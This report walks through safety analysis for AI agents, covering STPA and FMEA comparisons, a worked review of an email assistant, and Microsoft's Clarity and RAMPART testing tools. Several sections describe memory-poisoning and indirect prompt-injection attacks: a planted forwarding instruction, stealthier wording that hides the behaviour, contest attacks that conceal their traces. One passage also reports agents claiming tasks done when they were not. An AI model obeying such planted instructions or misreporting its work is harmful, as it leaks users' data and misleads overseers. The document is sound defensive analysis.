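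Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Two independent studies report less favorable results.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students derive safety requirements for the software in train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group used STPA on one system, FMEA on another and fault tree analysis on the third. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it.

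| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

With STPA, the students produced about a third more requirements than with FMEA and took about a quarter more time. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so they seem to compare how much each method produced, not how much of a known set of requirements it found. Each method had only three group results, and few of the students had experience of safety analysis.

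The other study compares hazards. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a system that brakes a car automatically to avoid a collision. One researcher used STPA and found 22 hazards, and another used FMEA and found 21. Together they had 30 distinct hazards. According to the study's matching table, 11 of the STPA hazards correspond to 13 of the FMEA ones, because two of the STPA hazards were broader. That leaves 11 that only the STPA analyst found and eight that only the FMEA analyst found. (The text puts the number unique to STPA at nine, apparently because it subtracts the 13 matching FMEA hazards from the STPA total.)

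The STPA analyst missed eight hazards that the FMEA analyst found, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that STPA finds everything FMEA does. But each method had only one analyst, so the difference may reflect the people as much as the methods. Of the hazards that only one analyst found, those caused by interactions between components were all found by the STPA analyst. The STPA analyst also described causes in more detail, but FMEA gave the team priority scores, which STPA has no step for. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other.

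Neither study can show how many hazards both methods missed. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing the causes analysts predicted with the hazards that occur over a system's lifetime. Nobody has yet had time to collect a lifetime record of hazards for agents.

### Labour and the diagram

STPA is the better method for failures like the leaked appointment, in which each part works and the parts together cause harm, but it takes more work than going down a list. For an agent with three tools, a team has to consider 12 combinations of tool and kind of unsafe action. With 20 tools there are 80. The user's own commands and any other agents add more, and each combination can produce several unsafe actions, each with several scenarios.

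STPA also takes skill. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) says that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. New practitioners may get stuck when they write scenarios, which is one reason *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure for that step. A catalogue is easier for beginners because they can start with an existing entry.

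The analysis also depends on the control diagram being complete. Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes about who controls whom usually matter little. If an analyst labels a command as feedback, for example, the same problem will come up when the team considers missing or delayed feedback. But this works only if the diagram includes the arrow. If an employee connects the meeting agent to a messaging app that the team didn't know about, the analysis won't cover anything the agent sends through it.

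Some tools are also too general for the method to work well. A tool that lets a coding agent run any command is a single arrow in the diagram, but the agent could use it to delete files, install software or send data elsewhere. "Runs a command when harmful" is correct but too vague to be much use. The team would have to split the arrow into the commands that matter, or give the agent narrower tools. Doshi and colleagues similarly prefer agents built for one task, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that can do anything.

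Catalogues can help with both problems. The team can use Microsoft's entries on supply chain compromise and plugin abuse to look for connections missing from the diagram, and can use many of OWASP's threats as causes in the scenarios. A team without time for a full STPA could use a catalogue for the whole design, then apply STPA's four kinds of unsafe control action to the few actions that would be expensive or hard to undo, such as paying, deleting, or sending something outside the company.

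## A complete review of an email assistant with memory

A team can combine the catalogues with STPA's four kinds of unsafe control action in a single review. The email assistant in Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy paper is a good test case because the red team that built it also attacked it and published the results. The assistant replies to an incoming email, ignores it or notifies the user. It has three kinds of memory and decides for itself what to store. Suppose a company wants to give its staff such an assistant and reviews the design before connecting it to a real mailbox.

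### Drawing the assistant

Microsoft describes the design in about a page and leaves out details that a reviewer needs, such as the full list of tools. *Long-Term Agentic Memory With LangGraph*, a course from the company whose software Microsoft used, supplies many of them. In it, LangChain's chief executive, Harrison Chase, builds an email agent with the same three ways of handling an email and the same three kinds of memory. *LangChain Interrupt Conference* (Wu, 2025) reproduces a sample email from LangChain's teaching material, and the harmless part of Microsoft's attack email matches it almost word for word. Microsoft doesn't mention the course, so the connection is an inference, and the team should mark anything taken from the course as assumed.

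| Part | What it does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Triage step | Labels each email "respond", "ignore" or "notify" | Labels stated; separate step assumed |
| Responding agent | Writes replies and chooses tools, using GPT-4o | Stated |
| Email tool | Sends mail to any address without the user's approval | Stated |
| Calendar tools | Check when the user is free and schedule meetings | Assumed |
| Semantic memory | Holds facts, which the agent finds by searching for similar text | Stated |
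| Episodic memory | Holds past examples that guide triage | Contents assumed |
| Procedural memory | Holds the assistant's own instructions | Contents assumed |
| Memory tools | Search, create, change and delete entries | Changing and deleting assumed |
| Separate memory for each user | Keeps one employee's entries away from another's | Assumed |

The drawing has three trust boundaries. The first is incoming email, which brings in text from strangers. The second is the agent's memory, because the agent later treats any of this text it has stored as its own knowledge. The third is the email tool, where information leaves the company.

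The course's lesson *baseline email assistant* has a flaw at the first boundary, where the triage step pastes the incoming email into a user message that tells the responding agent to answer it. The agent therefore receives a stranger's text in the same form as a request from the user. If the company's design does the same, the team has found a problem before consulting any catalogue.

Next, the team should find out everything that can cause a write to memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists four triggers: an explicit instruction, a standing rule in the agent's prompt, an automatic summary when a conversation ends or grows too long, and the agent's decision to turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. The first two apply to the email assistant. The team would have to ask the developers whether the other two do.

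Storing text from emails also makes the assistant useful. In another lesson, *email assistant with semantic memory*, the agent answers a question about missing documentation and then saves a note that the sender needs a follow-up. When the sender later asks for "any update on my previous ask", the agent finds the note and uses it to interpret the question. An instruction planted in an email would reach the agent through the same memory, so a ban on storing anything from emails would remove this feature along with the risk.

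### Answering OWASP's questions

The first three of OWASP's six questions are easy to answer. The assistant chooses its own steps, relies on stored memory and acts through tools, so 11 of the 17 threats apply. It must authenticate to use the mailbox, which adds identity spoofing. It also needs a person to deal with the emails it flags, which adds the two threats that involve people.

For the sixth question, whether the system has several interacting agents, "no" is a reasonable answer. The triage step only chooses a label and passes on the email. It doesn't negotiate, delegate or share conclusions. This is a judgement call, because the LangChain lesson calls the responding part a "sub agent" and Microsoft writes of "all agents" in the system. Answering "no" rules out the three threats specific to groups of agents and leaves 14.

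OWASP's sample analysis of a workplace copilot, which also reads email, lists only 11 threats. The six questions add resource overload, cascading hallucination and overwhelmed reviewers. Cascading hallucination belongs here because the assistant could store its own wrong conclusion and build on it in later replies.

The team should also ask where outsiders can put text, a question missing from OWASP's list. In this assistant, they can put it in any incoming email and any memory entry that came from one.

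### Adding failures that need no attacker

Most of the 14 threats involve an attacker, so the team needs other sources for ordinary mistakes. Microsoft's safety failure modes include "user impersonation", which applies here because replies go out under the employee's name. MAST, the list built from agent traces, includes step repetition, which could mean sending a reply twice. The 2026 study of software faults suggests adding a row for replies that rely on outdated facts.

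Applying STPA to the reply command adds two more failures. The assistant could ignore an important email ("needed but not given"), or it could send a reply that contains private information ("given when harmful"), as when the calendar agent told colleagues about a medical appointment.

A team can avoid dozens of overlapping rows by giving each harmful action one row and listing its possible causes there, instead of copying every entry from every list. For example, confidential mail could reach an outsider because of a planted memory, an instruction in the current email, a false sender or a mistyped address, and one control on the email tool might cover all four. Memory poisoning should still have its own row, because the planted entry remains after the team has blocked the email that brought it.

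### Filling in the worksheet

The team then works through the rows, looking for the conditions and controls in this design. The 2026 study *The Price of Safety* sorts defences against memory poisoning by whether they act before the agent stores something, when it retrieves something, or just before a memory affects a decision. A reviewer can look for a control at each of these points, and Microsoft's assistant has none.

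These seven rows are examples from the full worksheet.

| Failure mode | Can it happen here, and when? | What would prevent it | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant stores an instruction from an email and later obeys it (memory poisoning) | Yes. Anyone can email it, it chooses what to store, and nobody approves its messages | The email tool holds messages to new addresses until the user agrees | A record of which email each memory came from |
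| A reply gives someone private information about another person or project | Yes. Memory search matches topics and doesn't check who may know the answer | The agent can retrieve only entries that all the recipients may see | A log of the entries used in each reply |
| The assistant ignores an important email | Yes. It may resemble the example of an email to ignore | Triage labels doubtful emails "notify" | A daily list of ignored emails |
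| A reply relies on an outdated fact | Yes, if something changes and the old entry remains | Entries have dates, and the agent asks the user about conflicts | Corrections from users |
| A recipient mistakes the reply for the employee's own words | Yes, whenever a reply doesn't disclose the assistant | The mail system adds a fixed notice | A check of sent mail |
| The assistant sends a reply twice | Yes, if the email tool reports an error after sending and the agent tries again | The tool refuses a second reply to the same email | A count of duplicates in sent mail |
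| The assistant runs an attacker's code | **No.** None of its tools can run code | Not needed | Not needed; reopen if anyone adds such a tool |

The reviewer can rule out the last row because of a fact about the drawing. Expecting the model to refuse would not be a good enough reason, because an update might change that.

### Ranking the rows

The next table scores the six open rows from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, where a detection score of 10 means hardest to detect. The scores are illustrative because nobody has run this assistant in a real office and counted its failures.

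| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 9 | 4 | 9 | 324 | No, once mail has left |
| Important email ignored | 6 | 5 | 8 | 240 | Often, before a deadline |
| Outdated fact | 4 | 7 | 7 | 196 | Usually, with a correction |
| Private information in a reply | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 | No |
| Reply mistaken for the employee's words | 4 | 9 | 3 | 108 | Partly |
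| Reply sent twice | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 | Little harm to undo |

Multiplying the scores puts the outdated fact slightly above the leak of private information, although the leak is twice as severe on this scale and irreversible. The problem gets worse when the severities are further apart. Suppose the assistant could send secret merger terms to a journalist, with scores of 10, 2 and 3, and could also double-book a short meeting, with scores of 3, 4 and 5. Both products are 60, so a catastrophe for the company ranks equal to the loss of half an hour of somebody's time.

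Multiplying the scores treats rankings as measurements. A severity of 10 isn't known to be twice as bad as a 5, and the step from 2 to 3 may be much smaller than the step from 9 to 10. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores also give only 120 different products, with 24 combinations giving 60. If a team acts on every row whose product is above a threshold, such as 100, it can bring a row below the threshold by arguing the detection score down by a point or two.

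One alternative is to rank by severity first and use occurrence and detection only to order rows of similar severity. This moves the leak of private information from fourth place to second. However, almost any assistant that can send email could conceivably cause a disaster, so a team that scores the worst conceivable outcome will give almost every row a severity of ten. The team should score the worst outcome that it can describe a believable path to.

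In 2019, the car industry's American and German associations replaced the product of the three scores with an action-priority table, which gives each combination of scores a high, medium or low priority. Severity has the most influence, followed by occurrence and then detection. The table only partly solves the problem, because the merger leak and the double booking both get a low priority. A rare failure that the company would probably catch counts as well controlled, even at severity 10. That is sensible if the team has good evidence for its occurrence and detection scores, but a team designing a new agent usually doesn't.

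Reversibility may be the most practical way to rank an agent's failures. Reviewers can often judge it from the list of tools, without guessing how the model will behave. Nobody can reliably recall an email from another company's server, but the user can usually cancel a meeting. The team puts irreversible failures at the top and orders them by severity. This method also puts the leak second, and it needs no arithmetic.

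Published severity ratings are a poor substitute for the team's own. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) rate 12 examples of agent failures, five as critical and seven as high. They describe the ratings as their own unvalidated illustrations, reflecting typical high-stakes settings. In their critical example of memory contamination, an agent recalls a previous user's health data, which is a different failure from a planted instruction. Their ratings also account for how detectable a failure is, so copying them into the severity column would count detection twice.

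### Microsoft's test of the memory row

Microsoft's experiment provides some evidence for the first row. The red team sent the assistant an ordinary-looking question about software documentation, with an added request to remember to forward future replies about the company's code to an outside address. The team then sent 30 test emails. The assistant was supposed to ignore ten, notify the user about ten and answer ten. Only the last ten could trigger the planted instruction, because they called for replies about internal code.

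The attack succeeded in four of the ten relevant cases. In the other six, the assistant replied without checking its memory. The red team then changed the assistant's standing instructions, telling it to search its memory before responding to any email. The assistant did so every time, and the attack succeeded in over 80% of cases.

Four successes out of ten is a very imprecise result, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%. The interval assumes that the ten cases were independent, but they all depended on the same planted email, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

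Microsoft doesn't give the number of cases in the second phase. If it reused the ten emails, "over 80%" means at least nine successes. The interval for nine out of ten is about 55% to nearly 100%, which overlaps the first phase's interval, so the counts alone are weak evidence that the new instructions made a difference. The more convincing evidence is that Microsoft traced all six failed attacks to a skipped memory search, and the new instructions stopped the assistant from skipping it.

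None of these figures belongs directly in the occurrence column, because they measure what happens after an attacker has tried and the assistant has stored the instruction, not how often either occurs. They are more useful for the conditions column, where the team can now write that the attack depends on the assistant searching its memory.

Microsoft's findings also give some support to the detection score. The poisoned assistant handled unrelated emails correctly, so ordinary tests of its work would have shown nothing wrong. In one version of the attack, its replies mentioned the forwarding, but Microsoft found that a different wording made the behaviour much harder to notice.

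The most important lesson for a design review is that a sensible improvement, getting the assistant to consult its memory, reopened the row. The assistant's failure to do this had been blocking most of the attacks, though nobody had designed or documented it as a control. The new instructions also told the assistant to update its memory whenever it found new information relevant to the user's work. Microsoft didn't measure the effect of this second change, but Dash and colleagues identify such vague rules as a weakness because a planted entry can easily satisfy them.

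### What later studies found

Microsoft's result dates from 2025 and covers only one old model, GPT-4o. Some other early results were much higher. One prominent study reported planting false memories in over 95% of attempts, but it used largely idealised conditions, according to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026).

The problem persists in newer models. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with documents that contained planted memories, and measured storage, retrieval and use separately. When the planted memory was meant to change an agent's actions and the model managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored it in 91.5% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5%. Once a relevant memory had been stored and retrieved, though, GPT-5.5 acted on it in 79% of cases and Claude in 60%. A model that rarely stores bad memories may therefore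 still act on one that enters its memory some other way.

The difference between the models comes partly from how documents and memory tools are presented to them. GPT-5.5 stored fewer planted memories when the researchers presented these in the style of Claude or Gemini. This is good news for designers, who can change the software around a model much more easily than the model itself.

Dash and colleagues found something similar to Microsoft's prompt effect when they compared two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, running the same model. Hermes stores information more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when it decides to search. Attackers planted an entry in 67% of attempts on Hermes and 34% on OpenClaw. The planted entries then affected later behaviour in 65% of cases on Hermes and 17% on OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each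 type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw.

The two agents behind these figures differ in more than their memory settings, so comparing them shows the effect of memory less clearly than Microsoft's before-and-after test does. For email tasks, the researchers pasted the attack text beside the request, so they didn't test how a real agent fetches its mail.

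Defences that inspect text often miss attacks that look like ordinary information. The best of four prompt-injection filters in the same study caught 84% of attacks with recognisable commands or repetition, but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary facts or past experience. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a filter that caught 83% of indirect prompt injections but none of 360 false memories, which contained no instructions. The study also tested ranking memories partly by how trustworthy their source was. No setting worked, because an untrusted memory could never outrank a moderately relevant trusted one, even when the agent needed the untrusted one.

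Warnings in the prompt work well for some models. Pulipaka and colleagues told models not to form memories from outside documents and marked those documents as untrusted. This cut the rate at which GPT-5.5 stored planted preferences and beliefs from 99.8% to 1.8%, but DeepSeek V4-Pro's rate fell only from 96.2% to 68.2%. A company that relied on such a warning would have to test it again with every new model.

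A control just before the action avoids much of this difficulty. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a design in which the platform records where each memory came from and checks that origin before a risky action. The platform keeps this record separate from the memory's text, so it survives when a model summarises an email in its own words. The agent can still use a stranger's information in a reply, but it can't treat a stranger's email as permission to send mail to a new address.

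### Changing the design

Microsoft suggests requiring outside authentication or validation for every memory update, and checking retrieved memories before they influence the agent. The first would be tiresome if it meant asking the employee about every note. The second depends on recognising a bad memory, which the later studies show is hard.

LangChain's *Agents From Scratch*, a guide to building an email assistant, has a more practical arrangement for part of the problem. The user can review specific actions, such as sending an email or scheduling a meeting, and the assistant learns preferences from the user's feedback. The company could likewise let only user feedback, not incoming emails, change the assistant's instructions and triage examples. Notes about facts could still come from emails, with the software attaching the sender and date.

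The company could also have the employee approve every message. Syed and colleagues put drafting with human review in their lowest risk tier, and the change would help with several rows. But an employee who approves 60 replies a day may soon stop reading them. In the redesign below, the employee approves only messages to addresses that are not already in the conversation. That would have caught the forwarding in Microsoft's experiment, but it would not stop a reply that gives private information to the person who wrote in, so that row has a separate control.

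| Open row | Change to the design | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Hold messages to new addresses; let only the user's feedback change instructions and examples | Email platform engineer | Plant a harmless forwarding request and send related emails; nothing should reach the test address |
| Private information in a reply | Limit memory search to entries that every recipient may see | Memory engineer | Store an invented secret from one sender and have another ask about it |
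| Important email ignored | Flag doubtful emails and list ignored ones daily | Product manager | Run triage on old emails that staff have marked as important |
| Outdated fact | Date every entry and ask the user about conflicts | Memory engineer | Change a deadline in a later email, then ask for it |
| Reply mistaken for the employee's words | Add a fixed notice to each automatic reply | Communications manager | Check that the notice survives when the agent is told to remove it |
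| Reply sent twice | Refuse a second reply to the same email | Email platform engineer | Make the tool report an error after it has sent a message |

In the real worksheet, each owner should be a named person rather than a job title, so that reviewers know whom to ask about a late test. Tests that depend on the model's choices need many repetitions. If a planted memory failed in all ten trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%, by the same method that gives 12% to 74% for Microsoft's result. The rule that holds messages to new addresses is ordinary software, so engineers can test it directly, without waiting for the model to try to send one.

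The new approval step makes OWASP's threat of overwhelmed reviewers more serious than it was in the original design. An approval request could also leave out the address or the content, as in Microsoft's entry on consent. The team therefore adds two rows for these failures, with three controls. Each request shows the actual message and recipient, the software limits the number of requests from one conversation, and a request that gets no answer expires without sending anything.

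If a bad memory still gets through, the company can restore an earlier state, as in OWASP's playbook for memory. If the software has recorded the source of every entry, the company can often delete only the entries from the attacker's emails instead.

Finally, the worksheet should say what reopens the review:

- a change to the model, its instructions or the way it searches memory
- a new tool, especially one that runs code
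- a new source of text or a new way to write to memory
- memory shared between employees, or a second agent that exchanges messages with the first
- an incident, or a test that starts to fail

The first item, a change to the assistant's instructions, is the easiest to overlook because a developer can make it in a minute and may not think of it as a design change. OWASP recommends version control and peer review for prompts and memory definitions, as for program code. The company could set its code repository to require approval from the owner of the memory-poisoning row before anyone changes the assistant's instructions. Under that rule, Microsoft's edit, which told the assistant to search its memory and made memory poisoning more likely, would have needed that owner's approval.

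## Clarity and RAMPART: from design questions to repeatable tests

The worksheet for the email assistant ends with a test for every open row, and someone has to repeat those tests whenever the design changes. In May 2026 Microsoft released two open-source tools for the beginning and end of this work. Clarity gives a team questions to answer about its plans before anyone writes code. RAMPART turns failures that a team expects or has already seen into tests that run on every change. Both come from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which also produced the company's failure-mode catalogue, and Microsoft used them internally before the release, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*.

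Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* argues that the company's most expensive safety failures almost always come from a design decision nobody questioned, such as giving an agent a tool without working out what could go wrong.

### Clarity's questions

Clarity runs as a desktop program, in a browser or inside a coding agent. It leads the team through a conversation about the problem, possible solutions, how the chosen solution could fail, and the team's decisions.

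Microsoft gives the example of a team that wants to add live collaboration to a document editor. Clarity asks what should happen when two people edit the same paragraph, and whether users need to see each other's cursors or only need to be sure that nobody loses work. The two answers to the second question lead to different designs, which fail in different ways.

For the email assistant, a similar question would be whether staff need it to send replies or only draft them. If drafts are enough, the team can remove the email tool, and a planted memory alone can no longer make the assistant send anything outside the company. A catalogue review could reach the same conclusion through a row on excessive agency, but only after someone had added the tool to the drawing.

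For the failure analysis, several AI reviewers, which Microsoft calls "thinkers", independently examine the plan from angles including security, human factors, adversarial scenarios and operations. The team then works through the results with Clarity, grouping related failures, tracing chains of causes and planning how to manage the failures.

When reviewers work independently, one reviewer's first idea can't steer the others. But reviewers that run on the same language model may overlook the same things, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different experience. The choice of model could also matter a lot, as it did when Tetteh and colleagues had models carry out STPA.

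Microsoft says Clarity's failure analysis goes well beyond what a single reviewer would typically catch, but its announcement includes no comparison with a reviewer or a catalogue. The angles are also much broader than catalogue rows. A reviewer assigned to "security" might not think of memory poisoning, so a team can't assume the analysis covered every known failure. The team can check by going through a catalogue afterwards and noting which applicable rows Clarity missed. After a few projects, those notes would be better evidence of Clarity's value than the announcement.

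### Files that go stale

Clarity saves its results as plain text files in a `.clarity-protocol` folder next to the code. The files contain the problem statement, the reasons for the solution, the failure analysis and the main decisions, including the options the team rejected. Developers can then review changes to the failure analysis the same way they review changes to the code. This may help with an old problem in FMEA, where the analysis is done separately from the designers.

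Clarity also tracks which documents depend on which. If the problem statement changes, Clarity prompts the team to revisit the solution and the failure analysis. Suppose the company decides that the assistant should answer customers as well as colleagues. The team may have written the old analysis assuming that most senders were employees. Clarity would remind them to review it, but they would still have to decide whether it is wrong.

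Microsoft describes these links as connecting documents, so a developer who edited only the assistant's instructions might get no warning. In Microsoft's experiment, such an edit made memory poisoning much more likely to succeed. Tests that run on every change could catch the problem, as long as the team stores the instructions with the code.

### RAMPART's parts

RAMPART (Risk Assessment & Measurement Platform for Agentic Red Teaming) builds on PyRIT, an older Microsoft tool that security researchers use to attack finished AI systems from the outside. RAMPART is for engineers who are still building the system. They write tests for pytest, a common Python testing tool, and a server can run the tests whenever someone proposes a code change.

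This addresses a weakness of red teaming. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents, calls red teaming episodic because a team may find an important flaw in one version of an agent and never try the same attack on the next.

A RAMPART test combines the parts below, which Microsoft's *Overview* describes. The last column applies them to the assistant's memory-poisoning row.

| Part | What it does | In the email assistant's test |
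|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Connects RAMPART to the agent and declares what the test can observe | Connects to a copy of the assistant with a test mailbox |
| Session | Sends requests and returns the agent's replies and actions | One conversation with the assistant |
| Surface | Places test content where the agent will read it | Puts a harmless forwarding request in the mailbox |
| Driver | Supplies the user's prompts, either fixed or written by a language model | Asks for a reply to a related email |
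| Evaluator | Checks whether a specified event happened | Looks for mail to the test address |
| Report sink | Saves the results | Keeps a record for the row's owner |

Each repeated run starts a new session, but that doesn't necessarily clear the assistant's long-term memory. The team has to reset the memory between runs, or an instruction planted in one run could affect all the later ones.

RAMPART separates attacks from probes. In an attack, the evaluator checks for something the agent should not do, and the run is unsafe if it finds it. In a probe, the evaluator checks for something the agent should do, and the run is safe if it finds it. A team needs both, because an assistant that never answers email would pass every attack test.

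RAMPART supplies only one attack type, indirect prompt injection. Microsoft's *pytest Integration* lists nine built-in labels for sorting results, including hallucination and memory poisoning, but a label for a failure doesn't mean RAMPART includes a test for it. None of the labels is specifically for bypassing an approval step, the failure that Microsoft's red teamers exploited most consistently. Teams can add their own labels, but for many catalogue rows they will also have to write the scenario.

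### Judging by actions

RAMPART can check an agent's tool calls, the side effects of its actions and the text of its replies. The text alone is poor evidence of what the agent did. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, memory and access to a computer's files and commands. In several cases, the agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

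The team still has to choose the right action to check. Suppose the redesigned email assistant obeys a planted instruction and tries to send mail to a new address, but the email platform holds the message. An evaluator that checks for the tool call would mark the run unsafe, even though the control worked. To test the control, the evaluator should check whether the message went out. Counting attempted calls is also useful because it shows how much the company depends on the platform to stop them.

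A test can also pass because the adapter reports too little. If the adapter reports only text, an evaluator that checks for tool calls will never detect one. Microsoft's *Authoring Tests* warns that an empty list of tool calls means "no observations", not "nothing happened". If an adapter is declared to report tool calls but drops some, a dangerous agent could look safe. Before trusting a test, the team should deliberately make a copy of the assistant misbehave and confirm that the test fails.

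Some failures, such as a reply that reveals a secret in different words, don't correspond to a single event. RAMPART can use a language model to judge these. According to Microsoft's *API Reference*, the judge may give different verdicts on the same evidence, and its default instructions tell it to answer "not detected" when the evidence is ambiguous. In an attack test, ambiguous evidence therefore counts in the agent's favor, so a team testing for leaks may want to change the instructions.

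### What a pass means

Language models can behave differently each time, so RAMPART can repeat a test and apply a pass rule to the combined results. Microsoft's example rule is that an action "must be safe in at least 80 percent of runs".

Suppose an agent is safe 70% of the time and each run is independent. With ten runs, the chance of exactly *k* safe runs is:

C(10, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(10 − k)

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the ten runs are safe. The formula gives 23.3% for eight safe runs, 12.1% for nine and 2.8% for ten. These add up to about a 38% chance that the agent passes, although it falls well short of the standard. With 100 runs, the chance drops to about 2%.

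RAMPART's published code applies a stricter rule than the announcement describes. In Microsoft's *API Reference*, a group passes only if the share of safe runs meets the threshold and no run is unsafe. Eight safe runs and two that crashed would pass at a threshold of 80%, but nine safe runs and one unsafe run would fail. The threshold therefore sets how many crashed, missing or undecided runs the team will tolerate, which is none by default.

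The next table gives the chance of passing under each rule, assuming that every run ends as either safe or unsafe.

| Chance that a run is safe | At least 80% safe, 10 runs | At least 80% safe, 100 runs | No unsafe run in 10 | No unsafe run in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38% | 2% | 3% | Under 0.01% |
| 80% | 68% | 56% | 11% | Under 0.01% |
| 90% | 93% | Over 99% | 35% | Under 0.01% |
| 95% | 99% | Over 99% | 60% | 0.6% |
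| 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 90% | 37% |

Under the announced rule, extra runs make the verdict more accurate without changing the standard. The rule in the code sets a higher standard as the number of runs grows, so a team could make a test easier to pass by running it fewer times. The worksheet should therefore record the number of runs along with the result.

The stricter rule also produces many failures unrelated to the latest change. If a company has 20 tests of ten runs each, and each run has a 99% chance of being safe, at least one test will fail on about 87% of changes. Engineers may then start rerunning failed tests until they pass, which defeats the rule.

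The threshold may also have little effect on whether a change is blocked. Microsoft's *CI Integration* explains that each run counts as a separate pytest test and that RAMPART does not change pytest's exit codes. CI servers normally use the exit code to decide whether to block a change, so one failed run would usually block it even if the group met its threshold. Skipped runs could make a group fail without blocking the change. A team should try both cases before relying on the CI check.

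An 80% bar is far too low for an action that nobody can undo. An assistant could pass while sending confidential mail to an attacker in one attack out of five. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt. If an attack succeeded 3% of the time, 100 runs would show no failures about 5% of the time, yet an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 clean runs. For irreversible actions, it is better to put the control in ordinary software, like the rule that holds mail to new addresses, and use the repeated runs to look for ways around it.

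### Testing from a list and testing freely

A team can write RAMPART tests from the entries in a failure-mode catalogue or from what its testers find.

| | Catalogue-led testing | Ad hoc testing |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | From the first working version, then after every change | Usually in short campaigns on a nearly finished system |
| What counts as covered | Every applicable row has a test | Whatever the testers tried |
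| Whether others can repeat it | Yes, with the same scenario and pass rule | Only if the testers kept enough detail |
| What it can discover | Whether a known failure occurs, or has returned | New failures, and new ways to cause known ones |

Having a test for every row of a catalogue can still leave many failures untested. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a study of automated failure discovery, sorted 961 agent failures into eight fixed categories and placed 264 of them under "incomplete". When the researchers regrouped the failures by specific error, those 264 were spread across 163 groups. A team with one passing test for incomplete work would have checked very little of that category. The number of groups depends on how narrowly the researchers define an error, though, and one control may prevent failures in many groups.

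Counting successful attacks is also a poor way to measure coverage. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger collection of them may be the same attack repeated. Ad hoc testing has no natural end, and testers may stop finding problems because they have run out of ideas, even if the agent still has flaws.

### What 464 people found

The best argument for free exploration is that people who can change their approach after every attempt find things that a fixed set of tests won't. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, the attacker tried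 to make an email assistant mark an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. To count as a success, an attack usually had to cause the harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply.

The participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus, participants succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of succeeding, a tester who stopped after 100 attempts would have a 61% chance of finding nothing.

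Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Some of the broadest discoveries came from individuals. One person contributed a family of 63 similar attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The prize money was $40,000, or less than $5 per successful attack, though this excludes the cost of running the contest. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan has since relaunched its contests for agents with $300,000 in prizes.

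A fixed set of tests would probably not have matched this. Repeating one attack 100 times measures how reliably that attack works, but doesn't test for attacks that nobody has tried. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attackers have defeated defences that had a measured attack success rate of 0%.

The rates don't show how often such attacks succeed in ordinary use. Unlike many real attackers, participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. They also chose where to focus, and the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so part of the steady rise in successes may come from small variations on the same idea. Newer versions of the models have since been released.

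The contest is also evidence about only one kind of discovery. The organisers chose the failure mode, the place where the attacker's text would go and the harmful action, so participants found new causes of a failure already in every major catalogue. *Agents of Chaos*, whose researchers had more freedom, documents a wider range of problems, including unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another. A year of red teaming likewise led Microsoft to add seven entries to its list.

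### Keeping what testers find

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on all 13 models and two others. They worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks found through free exploration had become a test that could compare two versions of a model, which is how Microsoft intends RAMPART to be used.

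Some attacks that had fooled a model failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. A team should therefore run a new finding many times before fixing the problem, to learn how often the attack works. If the attack works half the time, five clean runs after the fix are reasonable evidence of improvement. If it works one time in ten, the team needs about 29 clean runs.

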